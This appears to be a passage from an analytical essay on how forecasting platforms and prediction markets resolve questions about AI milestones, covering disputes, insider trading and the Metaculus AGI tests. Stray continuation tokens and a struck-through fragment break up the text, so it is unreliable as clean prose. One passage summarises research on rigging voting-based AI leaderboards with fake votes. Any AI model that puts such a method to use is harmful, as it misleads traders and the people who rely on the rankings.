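$$q=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)(1-b)}.$$

Benchmarks often lose credibility after scores are already high, as SWE-bench Verified did, so $a$ is probably larger than $b$. With $p=50\%$, $a=30\%$ and $b=5\%$, her best report is about 42%, eight points below what she believes.

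Metaculus also annuls some questions that had no realistic way to resolve "No". Like the question about the end of the world, these questions reward dishonest forecasts, but here the safe answer is 100%. The three-route condition avoids this problem by setting a deadline. If all three routes have failed by then, the question resolves "No".

Administrators may clarify an open question, mostly when it is new or when the clarification fills a gap without changing the meaning much. A complaint about unclear wording needs stronger evidence if it is first raised after the question has closed.

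Metaculus can also correct a ruling that was wrong given the information available at the time. That wording probably excludes later changes to an answer key. For example, Epoch revised the scores for two FrontierMath problems in January 2026, but a ruling based on the earlier scores would still have been right when Metaculus made it. Even if Metaculus corrects a ruling, its *Rules for Competitions* normally leave prizes it has already announced unchanged.

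### When the source disappears

If a source becomes defunct, obsolete or inadequate, Metaculus' administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question's terms rule this out. This fits the default in Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* that a question tracks the "true answer" unless its author stresses otherwise. For example, a question about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA concerns the temperature, so another agency's figures could serve. A question about when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic, however, concerns the organisation's behaviour.

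Benchmark scores fit neither type well. NASA and other agencies measure the same planet, but there is no second way to measure a score on SWE-bench Verified. If the question is meant to be about programming ability, the administrators have to find a comparable test and convert the threshold. In effect, every Metaculus question that names a benchmark and doesn't forbid a replacement contains an equivalence route without the 95% bar. The administrators could also choose a poor replacement, for example by switching to SWE-bench Pro a few months before OpenAI stopped recommending it.

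Polymarket sometimes does the opposite. Its market *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* depends on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The market stays open if the leaderboard is temporarily unavailable, and resolves no if the leaderboard disappears for good. The price therefore depends partly on whether the website survives. If there is a 5% chance that the site closes before any model reaches the score, a yes contract is worth at most 95 cents, however good the models are.

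A contract on the same leaderboard, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, falls back on an unnamed alternative source. It breaks any remaining tie by alphabetical order of company name, so Google would beat xAI. Alphabetical order has no bearing on which model is best, but traders know the rule in advance and applying it requires no judgment.

Judging whether one benchmark can stand in for another takes time, and Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve. For questions that may be in the top 1% on the platform for impact, it can use a Resolution Council. The council can choose the outcome that best fits the question and its criteria, and Metaculus may replace a member who isn't available. A council may have only one member, which prevents a split vote but makes the outcome depend heavily on that person's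 views.

### Paying out a fraction

In February 2026, Kalshi avoided an all-or-nothing ruling on a contract about whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing the lyrics, but had no microphone. Polymarket resolved its contract yes, according to *It's Not On The House* (Adams, 2026). Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it was unclear whether she had sung. The company invoked a clause that gives it sole discretion in ambiguous cases, froze trading and paid the last traded price, which was 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no.

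One trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, and asked for roughly $3,700 in damages. The commission distanced itself from the dispute and stressed that the rulebooks belong to the platforms. So a yes contract on the same few seconds of dancing paid a dollar on one site and 26 cents on the other. The two sites' earlier prices were therefore forecasts of two different rulings. The same could happen with an AI system that passes a threshold on one harness but not on another.

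Settling at the last price distorts forecasts less than one might expect. Let $d$ be the chance of such a settlement and $q$ the chance of a yes if the platform rules normally. The fair price $p$ of a yes contract then satisfies

$$p=(1-d)q+dp,$$

which gives $p=q$ whenever $d$ is below 1. A fixed split does distort the price. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, lists an even split among the ordinary outcomes of a Polymarket contract. If there is a 20% chance of an even split, and otherwise a 10% chance of a yes, the contract is worth $0.8\times10+0.2\times50=18$ cents. The drawback of the last price is that traders who expect a freeze can profit by pushing the price up or down just before it.

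The Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* could resolve to its author's own probability that somebody could have beaten the Metaculus crowd with a pre-2026 AI system and four months of one engineer's time. It would resolve this way if no AI system beat the crowd before 2026 and no negative result came out in the last quarter of 2025.

This is a counterfactual route with a budget, which the 2019 mathematics question lacked. The payout also rises with the author's confidence instead of jumping at 95%. If the author is 90% confident, a yes contract pays 90% of its full value, whereas a council with a median confidence of 90% would have ruled no.

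But the payout depends on the opinion of one person, the market's author, who promised not to trade in the market and later said they regretted it. The author settled several details in the comments, such as whether limited fine-tuning would count. The four-month budget was also added there, and traders had a week to object to it. One trader who had bet on no wrote that the feat was possible in principle but might not happen in practice. A bet made for that reason could lose under the fallback, because the author would be judging what was possible in principle.

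### Disputes on Polymarket

Polymarket settles many of its contracts through UMA, a service that runs on a blockchain. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond to back it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), others then have between two hours and two days to dispute it, and the answer stands if nobody does. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's tokens submit hidden votes and later reveal them, which takes 48 to 96 hours. People with more tokens have more votes, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty.

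Many disputes don't reach a vote, because the first dispute can reset the question, and somebody then has to propose an answer again. In data up to a fixed point on the blockchain, Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals, a rate of 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* puts the rate at about 1.5%. A Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of the company's contracts trigger a vote. These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

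Most of the disputes may not involve disagreement about the criteria. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026), a study of past Polymarket disputes, found that more than half arose because somebody had proposed an answer before the specified time. Even so, the low overall dispute rate is weak evidence of how often questions about AI milestones would be disputed, because many Polymarket contracts are on things like cryptocurrency prices, where there is little to argue about.

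Polymarket can also change the text voters apply. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, about one for every 120 questions. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, which is better than changing the rules during a dispute. But a trader who bought a contract on a reasonable reading of the old text can still lose money when the clarification appears. Polymarket has also, though rarely, overruled UMA.

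Outside judges have an advantage when a contract concerns the platform itself. One contract asked whether Polymarket's US platform would launch by the end of 2025, and by early December it had drawn over $59 million in bets. The company had opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether this counted as going "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the outcome went to a token vote. A ruling by Polymarket on its own launch would hardly have been more credible. A question about when a laboratory will release a model can be ambiguous in the same way if the laboratory first gives the model to a few selected customers.

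### Voters with money on the answer

Outside judges are less useful if they have bet on the result. In 2026, The Wall Street Journal compared a year of votes by UMA token holders with Polymarket's trading data. It linked at least 60% of active voters directly to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had a financial stake in the contract in more than 300 disputes, or nearly one in five. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. UMA does nothing to stop token holders from voting on their own bets.

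These figures show an opportunity for manipulation, but not how often anyone used it. A dispute would count among the 300 even if the only voter with a bet had $50 at stake and too few tokens to change the result. The true numbers may also be higher, because the newspaper could only count voters whose trading accounts it could identify.

A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and that the complaints came from a small number of traders who had lost money. Polymarket's spokeswoman cited the 0.2% and said that UMA distributes authority across a transparent framework instead of giving it to a single decision maker. That is formally true, but authority is not widely distributed when ten wallets have a majority of the votes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) also describes how a few token holders can influence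 an outcome if voting power becomes concentrated or participation is low.

The 0.2% figure shows that token holders don't decide most contracts, but it doesn't measure how well they decide the ones that reach them. Disputes are also becoming more common. When the article appeared, there had been more than 1,150 in 2026, already exceeding the total for 2025, although trading had also grown quickly.

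One voter, who calls himself Scout, admitted that he routinely bet on disputed contracts while voting on them. He argued that voters without a stake spend five minutes at most on a case, while people like him have a reason to study it carefully. He has a point about effort, but a bettor also has a reason to ignore evidence against her position, because she profits when her side wins, whether or not it is right. UMA.rocks, a service that lets token holders pool their votes, dismissed Scout from its voting committee over allegations of earlier market manipulation, which he denied.

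The penalty for minority votes rewards voters for predicting the majority, although it is meant to push them towards the correct answer. A voter who thinks the answer is no but expects most others to vote yes is safer voting yes. A large majority is therefore hard to interpret. In one dispute, 87% of the tokens went to the view that Israel's truce with the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah. The case for that view may have been strong, or voters may have expected each other to accept it.

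Liu and colleagues explain how an attack on the vote that settles a market could be profitable. Once the true outcome is clear, contracts on the losing side trade near zero. At two cents each, $20,000 would buy a million contracts, which would pay $1 million if the vote went the wrong way. The attack is unprofitable only if the people who swing the vote would lose at least as much as they gain. UMA relies partly on the expectation that a corrupt ruling would lower the value of its tokens, but that loss doesn't depend on how much money is at stake in the market.

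Liu and colleagues' main example of a wrong ruling is a March 2025 contract, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. They say no qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed resolving the contract as yes, and after a challenge the final ruling was yes.

One proposal would add a second tier to resolution by vote. Anyone who posted a bond could appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of people who had voted incorrectly and use them to compensate traders. The system would also pay voters for their effort. In a simulation with historical data, rewards of up to about $120 per market were enough for 99% of the markets that the system accepted, under the baseline assumptions. The design still requires a final reviewer whom people trust, and choosing one is hard when experts disagree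 about what a benchmark result means.

### Surveys that ask the panel

A question can also treat expert opinion as the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, and its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, resolves according to whether most panelists agree that AGI exists. This kind of question doesn't depend on a benchmark that might close or leak, and no laboratory can resolve it by tuning a model for a particular test.

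A bare majority is a much lower standard than the 95% confidence that the three-route condition requires. The panel can say yes if its median member thinks a system is slightly more likely than not to meet the definition, whereas the 2019 council would have said no.

The choice of panelists matters most when opinion is closely divided. If 45% of all qualified experts think that AGI exists, and a survey asks a random 100 of them, the chance that a majority of the sample will agree is about 13%. If the organisers ran the survey four times with new samples and accepted the first majority, the chance would rise to 44%. This is another example of the winner's curse, with opinions in place of scores. Asking the same people every time would reduce the problem, but over decades panelists retire, and someone has to choose their successors.

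People who both forecast and judge also have a mild conflict of interest. A panelist who had predicted AGI for 2060 would have to admit a large error to agree that it existed in 2030. One reluctant person rarely changes the majority in a big panel, but the effect could be larger if most panelists had made similar forecasts.

### AI systems as resolvers

Human judges are slow, so Bosse and colleagues tried having AI agents with web access write and resolve questions. The agents wrote 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of source material, mostly news articles. Other agents then filtered out questions that were ambiguous, low-quality or hard to check, and removing duplicates left 1,499. Three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro later looked up the answer to each question, and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 ruled where they disagreed.

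To check the results, the team paid an expert forecaster to resolve a random sample of 100 questions. The expert found three that should have been annulled, all because data were unavailable. Starting with a uniform prior over the failure rate, the researchers estimated it as

$$\frac{3+1}{100+2}\approx3.9\%,$$

which is the basis for their claim that about 96% of the questions were sound. The automated resolver made four errors on the same 100 questions. The same formula gives an error rate of 4.9%, or an accuracy of about 95%.

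The researchers compare their 4% with Metaculus' historical annulment rate of about 8%. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95% interval for their estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. Their questions also had less time to develop problems, since they all had to resolve by the end of 2025, about three months after the agents wrote them, while Metaculus keeps some questions open for many years.

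A second check was less favourable. External forecasters rated 149 of the questions and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, which is also about 8%. They rejected another 25 as trivial or uninteresting. (The paper gives 122 as the number accepted, but its percentages fit 112.)

The 95% accuracy is good but less impressive than it sounds, because about 71% of all the questions resolved no, and a program that always answered no would have matched that figure. The agents were worse at recognising failed questions. They caught only one of the three in the sample, and without the Claude agent they would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* suggests using language models as a middle layer that settles ordinary cases and passes truly ambiguous ones to people, which requires models that can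 detect ambiguity.

The agents had trouble with web pages that load their content dynamically, and with events that would get little coverage if they happened. Both problems could affect questions about AI milestones. Leaderboards are often interactive, and to rule that no system reached 70% by December, a resolver has to be fairly sure that it would have found an obscure paper reporting that result. The choice of model also mattered. For a question about what a government website had listed during a given period, the Gemini agent relied on the current page, while the Claude agent sometimes looked for archived copies.

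Using three agents helped only partly, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Two copies with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted copy on about 100, so varying the prompts made the votes a little more independent. Using a model from another company probably helped more.

The time saved is considerable, because resolving all 1,499 questions by hand would have taken about 325 hours. The expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI assistance. However, AI wasn't among the 12 topics that the researchers identified in their set, so their accuracy figures don't cover a case in which one of Google's models has to decide whether another reached a score.

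### Insiders and leaderboards

Traders can have conflicts of interest too, especially if they work for the company a question is about. OpenAI fired an employee after an investigation into activity on prediction markets, including Polymarket. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired, a senior executive told staff that the person had used confidential company information. OpenAI didn't identify the employee or the trades.

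Other cases are only suspected. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, all on events related to OpenAI. Thirteen new wallets had bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI presented its web browser. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

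Some of these traders may just have been lucky. If 1,000 accounts each make a bet with a 5% chance of success, about 50 will win, and they will seem suspiciously well informed to anyone who looks only at the winners. Luck is a less plausible explanation when a cluster of new wallets bets large sums on the same outcome within hours.

People who work for the organisation that publishes the answer to a question may be able to bet on it before it is public, as a case outside AI illustrates. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with insider trading. They allege that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using the company's data on the most searched people of 2025 before Google published it (Fortune, 2026). Employees of a benchmark's maker could have a similar advantage, since they may see a score before it appears on the leaderboard.

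For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other organisations and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception, and had updated its policy before it dismissed the employee. Metaculus bars its own and its partners' employees, and members of their households, from its competitions. The rule would cover a laboratory's staff only if the laboratory were a partner.

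Insider bets can make a price more accurate, which may suit people who only want the forecast. But if insiders bet only hours before a launch, the forecast improves too late to be much use. Other forecasters also have less reason to research a question if they expect to lose to someone who already knows the answer.

It would be worse if traders could change the answer to a question they had bet on. Chatbot Arena scores, for example, depend on users' votes and are also used to settle bets. Polymarket had a contract on whether any Gemini 3 model would reach a given Arena score by the end of 2025, and 821 traders traded $485,000 on it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested an attack on an offline copy of the Arena and found that, without bot protection or other defences, about 1,000 votes were enough to move a chosen model up or down the ranking.

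*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes can change a ranking. On a leaderboard with 1.7 million votes, that would be about 50 votes. A trader might need a different number to manipulate a ranking, because the researchers could choose which votes to remove, while a trader can only add votes and the operator may block them. Contracts on which model ranks first are probably easier to manipulate than contracts on a score, since two leading models may be almost level. A contract on a score becomes vulnerable when a model is just below the threshold.

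The Gemini contract resolved yes if a model had the required score "at any point" before the deadline, so a manipulator would have needed to succeed only once. Requiring the model to keep the score for two weeks would make an attack harder and give the operator time to remove false votes. It would also stop a brief lucky peak from resolving the question.

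## The Metaculus questions on general AI

Two long-running Metaculus questions each require a single system to pass four unrelated tests. A system might pass one threshold with a lucky score, but it is unlikely to pass all four tests by luck. The weaker question asks when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive, and the stronger one asks about the first "general" system. Both accept more than one kind of evidence. Neither had resolved by 26 October 2026, although some forecasters had long argued that the weaker one was effectively settled.

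### Four tests and one system

A Metaculus user named Anthony opened the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), on 18 January 2020. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Scott Alexander still described it as a question about the "first AGI" a year later on his blog, in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). By March 2023, Metaculus had changed the title to "weakly general AI" and kept the four tests. The stronger question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020.

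| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a Winograd-style test | At least 90% on average on MMLU |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages | At least 90% on interview-level APPS problems, first answer only |
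| Acting in a world | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or the equivalent, from instructions |

In a Winograd test, the test-taker has to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences that take common sense to interpret. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and APPS is a set of programming problems. A typical college-educated person should find the weaker question's tests easy, while the stronger question's tests only have to be possible for some people.

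Both questions also require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress in a game. Four separate programs behind one interface wouldn't qualify. It's less clear whether a language model that uses a specialised program as a tool to play the game would.

Requiring all four tests protects well against luck. In the earlier example, a system with a true accuracy of 66% had a 23% chance of scoring 70% on a 100-item test. If it had to pass four such tests, with luck independent across them, its chance would be $0.23^4$, or about 0.3%. The chance that at least one of 20 such systems succeeds would fall from 99.5% to about 5%. But once three of the tests have become easy, the outcome depends on luck in the fourth, and if nobody runs the fourth, the question stays open.

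### What counts as evidence

The weaker question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can satisfy the criteria. If people dispute whether it does, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The stronger question adds a vote by the same kind of committee as a third way to resolve, and resolves by whichever of the three comes first. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the stronger question in full for a mirror market.

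This small difference in wording changes what the committee can do. Write $D$ for a demonstration, $S$ for a developer's statement and $V$ for a favourable vote. When somebody disputes the evidence, the weaker question requires

$$Y=(D\ \text{or}\ S)\ \text{and}\ V,$$

while the stronger one requires

$$Y=D\ \text{or}\ S\ \text{or}\ V.$$

The committee can block a doubtful claim on the weaker question, but on a literal reading of the stronger one, it can only provide another way for the question to resolve yes. Metaculus would still have to decide whether a statement was credible, but the text doesn't assign that decision to the committee.

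A demonstration corresponds to the report route that Lagerros and Goldhaber proposed in 2019. The developer's statement is closer to their counterfactual route, because the system only has to be *able* to pass the tests. But the Metaculus questions require the system to exist, and its developers vouch for it, whereas the council that Lagerros and Goldhaber proposed would be made up of outsiders and could consider a system that nobody had built.

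Some of the tests in the Metaculus questions allow substitutes, such as a "comparable data set" for the Winograd test or a sufficiently similar demonstration for the model car, but neither question has a separate equivalence route. The Montezuma's Revenge test allows no substitutes, so success at other games, including those in the ARC-AGI benchmarks, doesn't count. The committee also has no 95% bar, and its members could reasonably apply different standards of proof.

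The date rule is clearer than in the 2019 condition. Both questions resolve to the date someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes later. A slow committee therefore doesn't push back the resolution date, but forecasters may spend months predicting a date that has already passed.

### A Turing test without a contest

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a program and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest with a silver medal for a program that fooled enough judges by text. An article in the International Herald Tribune (2001) and the post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, written in May 2023, both put the requirement at half the judges, but a former judge puts it at three out of four in *Who's there?*.

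In the 2018 final, each of four judges questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes per round. If a program were indistinguishable from a person, each judge would be wrong half the time. The program would then have an 11/16 (69%) chance of fooling at least two of the four judges and a 5/16 (31%) chance of fooling at least three. Even a perfect imitation would often miss the medal, so "reliably" can't mean winning nearly every contest.

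The organisers switched to a format without judges in 2019 and then discontinued the prize. The weaker question's first test no longer has an organiser, but it is still usable because the criteria mention a test "of the type" that would win the silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was about the medal itself. It opened on 24 September 2021 and resolved as Ambiguous on 27 October, presumably because the contest no longer existed.

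Metaculus' administrators then had to decide what the "type" was. They looked at old transcripts, saw that judges had asked chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the test should be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. This requirement rules out a casual chat with people who know nothing about AI, but it doesn't specify how long the conversations must be or how many judges the system must fool.

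GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025. Participants in *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a discussion of the result, noted that it fits Turing's prediction about "five minutes of questioning". Five minutes is a fifth of a Loebner round and far short of the two hours that the stronger Metaculus question requires. Longer questioning gives a judge time to find a weakness and keep returning to it, which is why the 2023 post calls the two-hour test the hardest of the four.

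Developers also have little commercial reason to build a system that would pass. Steve Worswick, who created the program that won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea". A developer would have to train a model to hide what it knows. This probably wouldn't be hard, but an ordinary assistant would fail without that training.

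Forecasters have long struggled with this test. By December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to predictions with the crowd at 60% and was awaiting a ruling. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader asked what would happen if nobody ran the Loebner test but experts thought a system would pass. The market's author replied that he would rule yes if he and most industry experts considered the system weak AGI. This added a counterfactual way to resolve yes that the Metaculus question gives only to developers, so the two forecasts no longer concerned the same thing.

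### The two exams

The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four tests as met in February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. The list is reasonable evidence about AI in general, but it doesn't meet the question's requirement that a single system pass every test, though a newer model can probably do whatever the older ones did.

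Blockchain.News also reports that independent confirmation of the three results varies. Whether a model passes the Winograd test also depends on the data set, since the criteria allow any comparable one on which people score at least 90%. The criteria do not limit training data for this test, so a model that had memorised the answers would pass.

The author did try to exclude memorisation from the SAT condition. The original criteria allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, but they permit other mathematics problems. The required score, the 75th percentile, was 600 in 2016, and OpenAI reported GPT-4 results around or above that level. But one Manifold trader was willing to bet that every current language model had seen SAT questions in training, and that nobody would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria".

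This limit creates the reverse of a trivial pathway, since a system could be far better at mathematics than the test requires and still fail because its developer collected training data in the usual way. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so they couldn't easily confirm a pass either. Forecasters have since quoted the criterion without the limit on training data, which suggests that Metaculus dropped it. If so, the test is now very easy to pass, but people who forecast under the original wording were predicting when a system would pass a harder one.

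### Twenty-four rooms

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid, collects keys and opens doors. The game is difficult for learning programs because rewards are rare and there are many ways to die. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player can finish the first level by visiting only 15 of its 24 rooms. A video of a system clearing the level might therefore show only those 15, and whoever wanted to resolve the question would have to get the system to explore the other nine.

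Specialised programs can find every room, but they usually take too long. *TopoExplore* (2026) compared a new exploration method with an established one, Go-Explore, on the same 50 random seeds. Go-Explore reached the last room in 62% of runs and the new method in 60%. The median successful run took 42 million frames with Go-Explore and 43 million with the new method.

At the Atari's 60 frames per second, the limit of 100 hours is

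$$100\times3{,}600\times60=21.6\text{ million frames}.$$

The median successful run of Go-Explore therefore took about 194 hours, nearly twice the limit. A few runs may have been fast enough, but these programs can't take the SAT or pass for a person, so they wouldn't resolve the question anyway.

The question depends on whether a general model can learn Montezuma's Revenge, and few developers have a reason to test this. It's also unclear what "learn" means for a language model trained on walkthroughs of the game. Those walkthroughs might include the locations of the keys, which would help the model play better but make it a poor example of learning from visual input.

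*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question is already "resolved in spirit". Its author tested Operator, OpenAI's computer-using agent, on a simple platform game he had designed to have similar abstract complexity but be easier for Operator to see. Operator worked out several game elements but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see itself climbing. It finished the game after the author explained the problem and told it to keep pressing "up".

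I̶t̶

 is hard to count this as a pass. The author removed much of the visual difficulty and coached the agent through the rest, while the criterion requires a system to learn from the screen alone. An equivalence route would at least have let a council consider the argument, but I doubt that a careful one would have been 95% confident.

### Cars, code and old benchmarks

The main problem with the written tests in the stronger question has been a lack of published results. In *Forecasting AGI*, Ånestrand (2025) reported that as of February 2025, GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, just below the required 90%. For APPS he found only a score of 22%, from the older GPT-4, and most of the best models had no published result on either test. He guessed from o3's score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified that it would get more than half of APPS right, which is a sensible guess but not enough to resolve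 a question.

The APPS criterion counts only a model's first answer, which is a good safeguard because it stops a developer from generating many programs and submitting the best. However, if more than 10% of the problems had tests that rejected correct code, even a perfect programmer would score below 90%. Flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified cause the same kind of problem.

The MMLU criterion has changed since the question opened. The text on Manifold requires at least 75% in every subject as well as 90% on average, but by March 2026 the version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* required only the average. A model that averages 92% but gets 60% in one subject fails the first version and passes the second. The change prevents a bad answer key in one subject from making a system fail, but it also allows a system with a serious gap in its knowledge to pass.

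The model car requirement is probably the furthest from being met. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of several robot bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. Progress with the four-legged robot has been fast. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do Anthropic's set of tasks at all on its own, while people working with it needed 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes.

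It failed the task of repositioning a ball. Assembling a model car takes much finer handling of many small parts, so these results are only weak evidence about the criterion. The wording does allow "appropriate actuators", so a developer may choose the best available hands.

### When the developer is the witness

A developer's statement can make up for tests that nobody publishes. The company can describe a model that outsiders can't yet use, and may have run the tests privately. But it gains publicity, and perhaps investment, from being first. One Manifold trader compared asking industry experts about AI to asking car salesmen how good a car is, and the comparison applies even more to developers.

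This problem grows with the number of developers. Suppose five companies have systems that don't meet the criteria, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of confidently claiming otherwise. The chance that at least one does so within a year is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%. Whoever applies the criteria must then reject that claim, and the word "credible" is the only basis in the text for doing so.

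So far, companies don't seem to have rushed to make such claims. A Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release resolved no. This is limited reassurance, because a developer could resolve either question without using the word "AGI", by stating that its model would pass the four tests. A company with a qualifying system might also never mention specific tasks such as the 24 rooms or the Ferrari, in which case its statements couldn't resolve the questions.

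A better version would require the developer to publish its test conditions and let an outsider repeat the weakest result within a few months. The weaker question's committee could ask for this informally before ruling.

The committee has its own weakness, because the author both votes and picks the other two voters. If he has made up his mind and each expert independently agrees with him half the time, the committee sides with him in 75% of cases. Choosing experts who already share his views would raise that figure. The author could also die before he is needed, since the questions are due to close in 2200 and 2199. The text doesn't name a successor, although Metaculus would presumably appoint one.

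### A longer Turing test

Some of these difficulties led Matthew Barnett to write a separate Metaculus question about conversation alone, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Judges must question the system for at least two hours. The judges and human participants must all be experts on AI and its typical failures, and must try in good faith to expose the machine.

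To pass, the AI has to convince at least half the judges that it is more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With five human participants, this means that at least half the judges must rank it above at least one of them. An AI indistinguishable from the humans would have a one in six chance of being ranked last by each judge. With four judges, it would pass about 98% of the time, compared with 69% under the easier reading of the Loebner rule. Barnett's test is therefore harder for an imperfect system but much fairer to a very good one.

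The criteria require a credible document reporting the result, and Metaculus' administrators judge whether the test was well designed and free of cheating and conflicts of interest. The stronger AGI question gives them similar power over its own Turing test. This power is effectively a veto, which the three-route condition lacked, but forecasters have to guess how strictly the administrators will use it.

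In October 2025, the median forecast for when an AI would pass Barnett's test was 10 May 2029, with an upper quartile in October 2033. Forecasters therefore put the chance of a pass before 2030 between 50% and 75%. At about the same time, forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass a related test, taken from a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may not mean much. But the parties to a bet have a reason to make sure the test is run, and nobody has such a reason for Barnett's test.

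### What the forecasts measure

On 26 October 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from 26 March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. About 1,800 people had forecast on the first question and 1,900 on the second.

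The weaker question's lower quartile was already a month in the past. Some of the probability on past dates may come from forecasts that people haven't updated. But some could also be deliberate, because a later ruling can set the resolution date to the day somebody first described a qualifying system. A forecaster who thinks such a system already exists should put some probability on past dates.

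Other sources often quote outdated forecasts. One copy of the stronger question, labelled October 2025, shows 1,421 forecasters and a median of November 2031, but by August 2025 the question already had 1,741 forecasters and a median of July 2032. By 30 October 2025 the median was June 2033.

The median forecast for the weaker question moved earlier and then later. It was 2036 in February 2021. In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that it was a little over two years away, or around mid-2025. It was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and 17 October 2027 two months later. Models improved greatly over this period, so the later delays probably have more to do with the remaining tests, and with who will run them, than with a slowdown in AI.

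When a commenter under Leong's post asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI after GPT-4, Erich Grunewald replied that they were forecasting the specific criteria instead. David Mathers added that the tests matter mainly as proxies for more important abilities. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the stronger question won't be general enough for the market's author to call it AGI. Very little play money was behind that price, but a system could talk, code, answer exam questions and build a model car without being able to do most people's jobs.

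## AI milestones of 2025 and 2026 whose answer depended on how they were tested

The Metaculus questions on general AI are still open partly because nobody has run the remaining tests. For several other milestones of 2025 and 2026, people ran tests but got more than one answer, so the outcome depended on which graders, harness or scoring rule the question accepted.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

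The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for high school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and each problem is worth seven points. In 2025, a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points.

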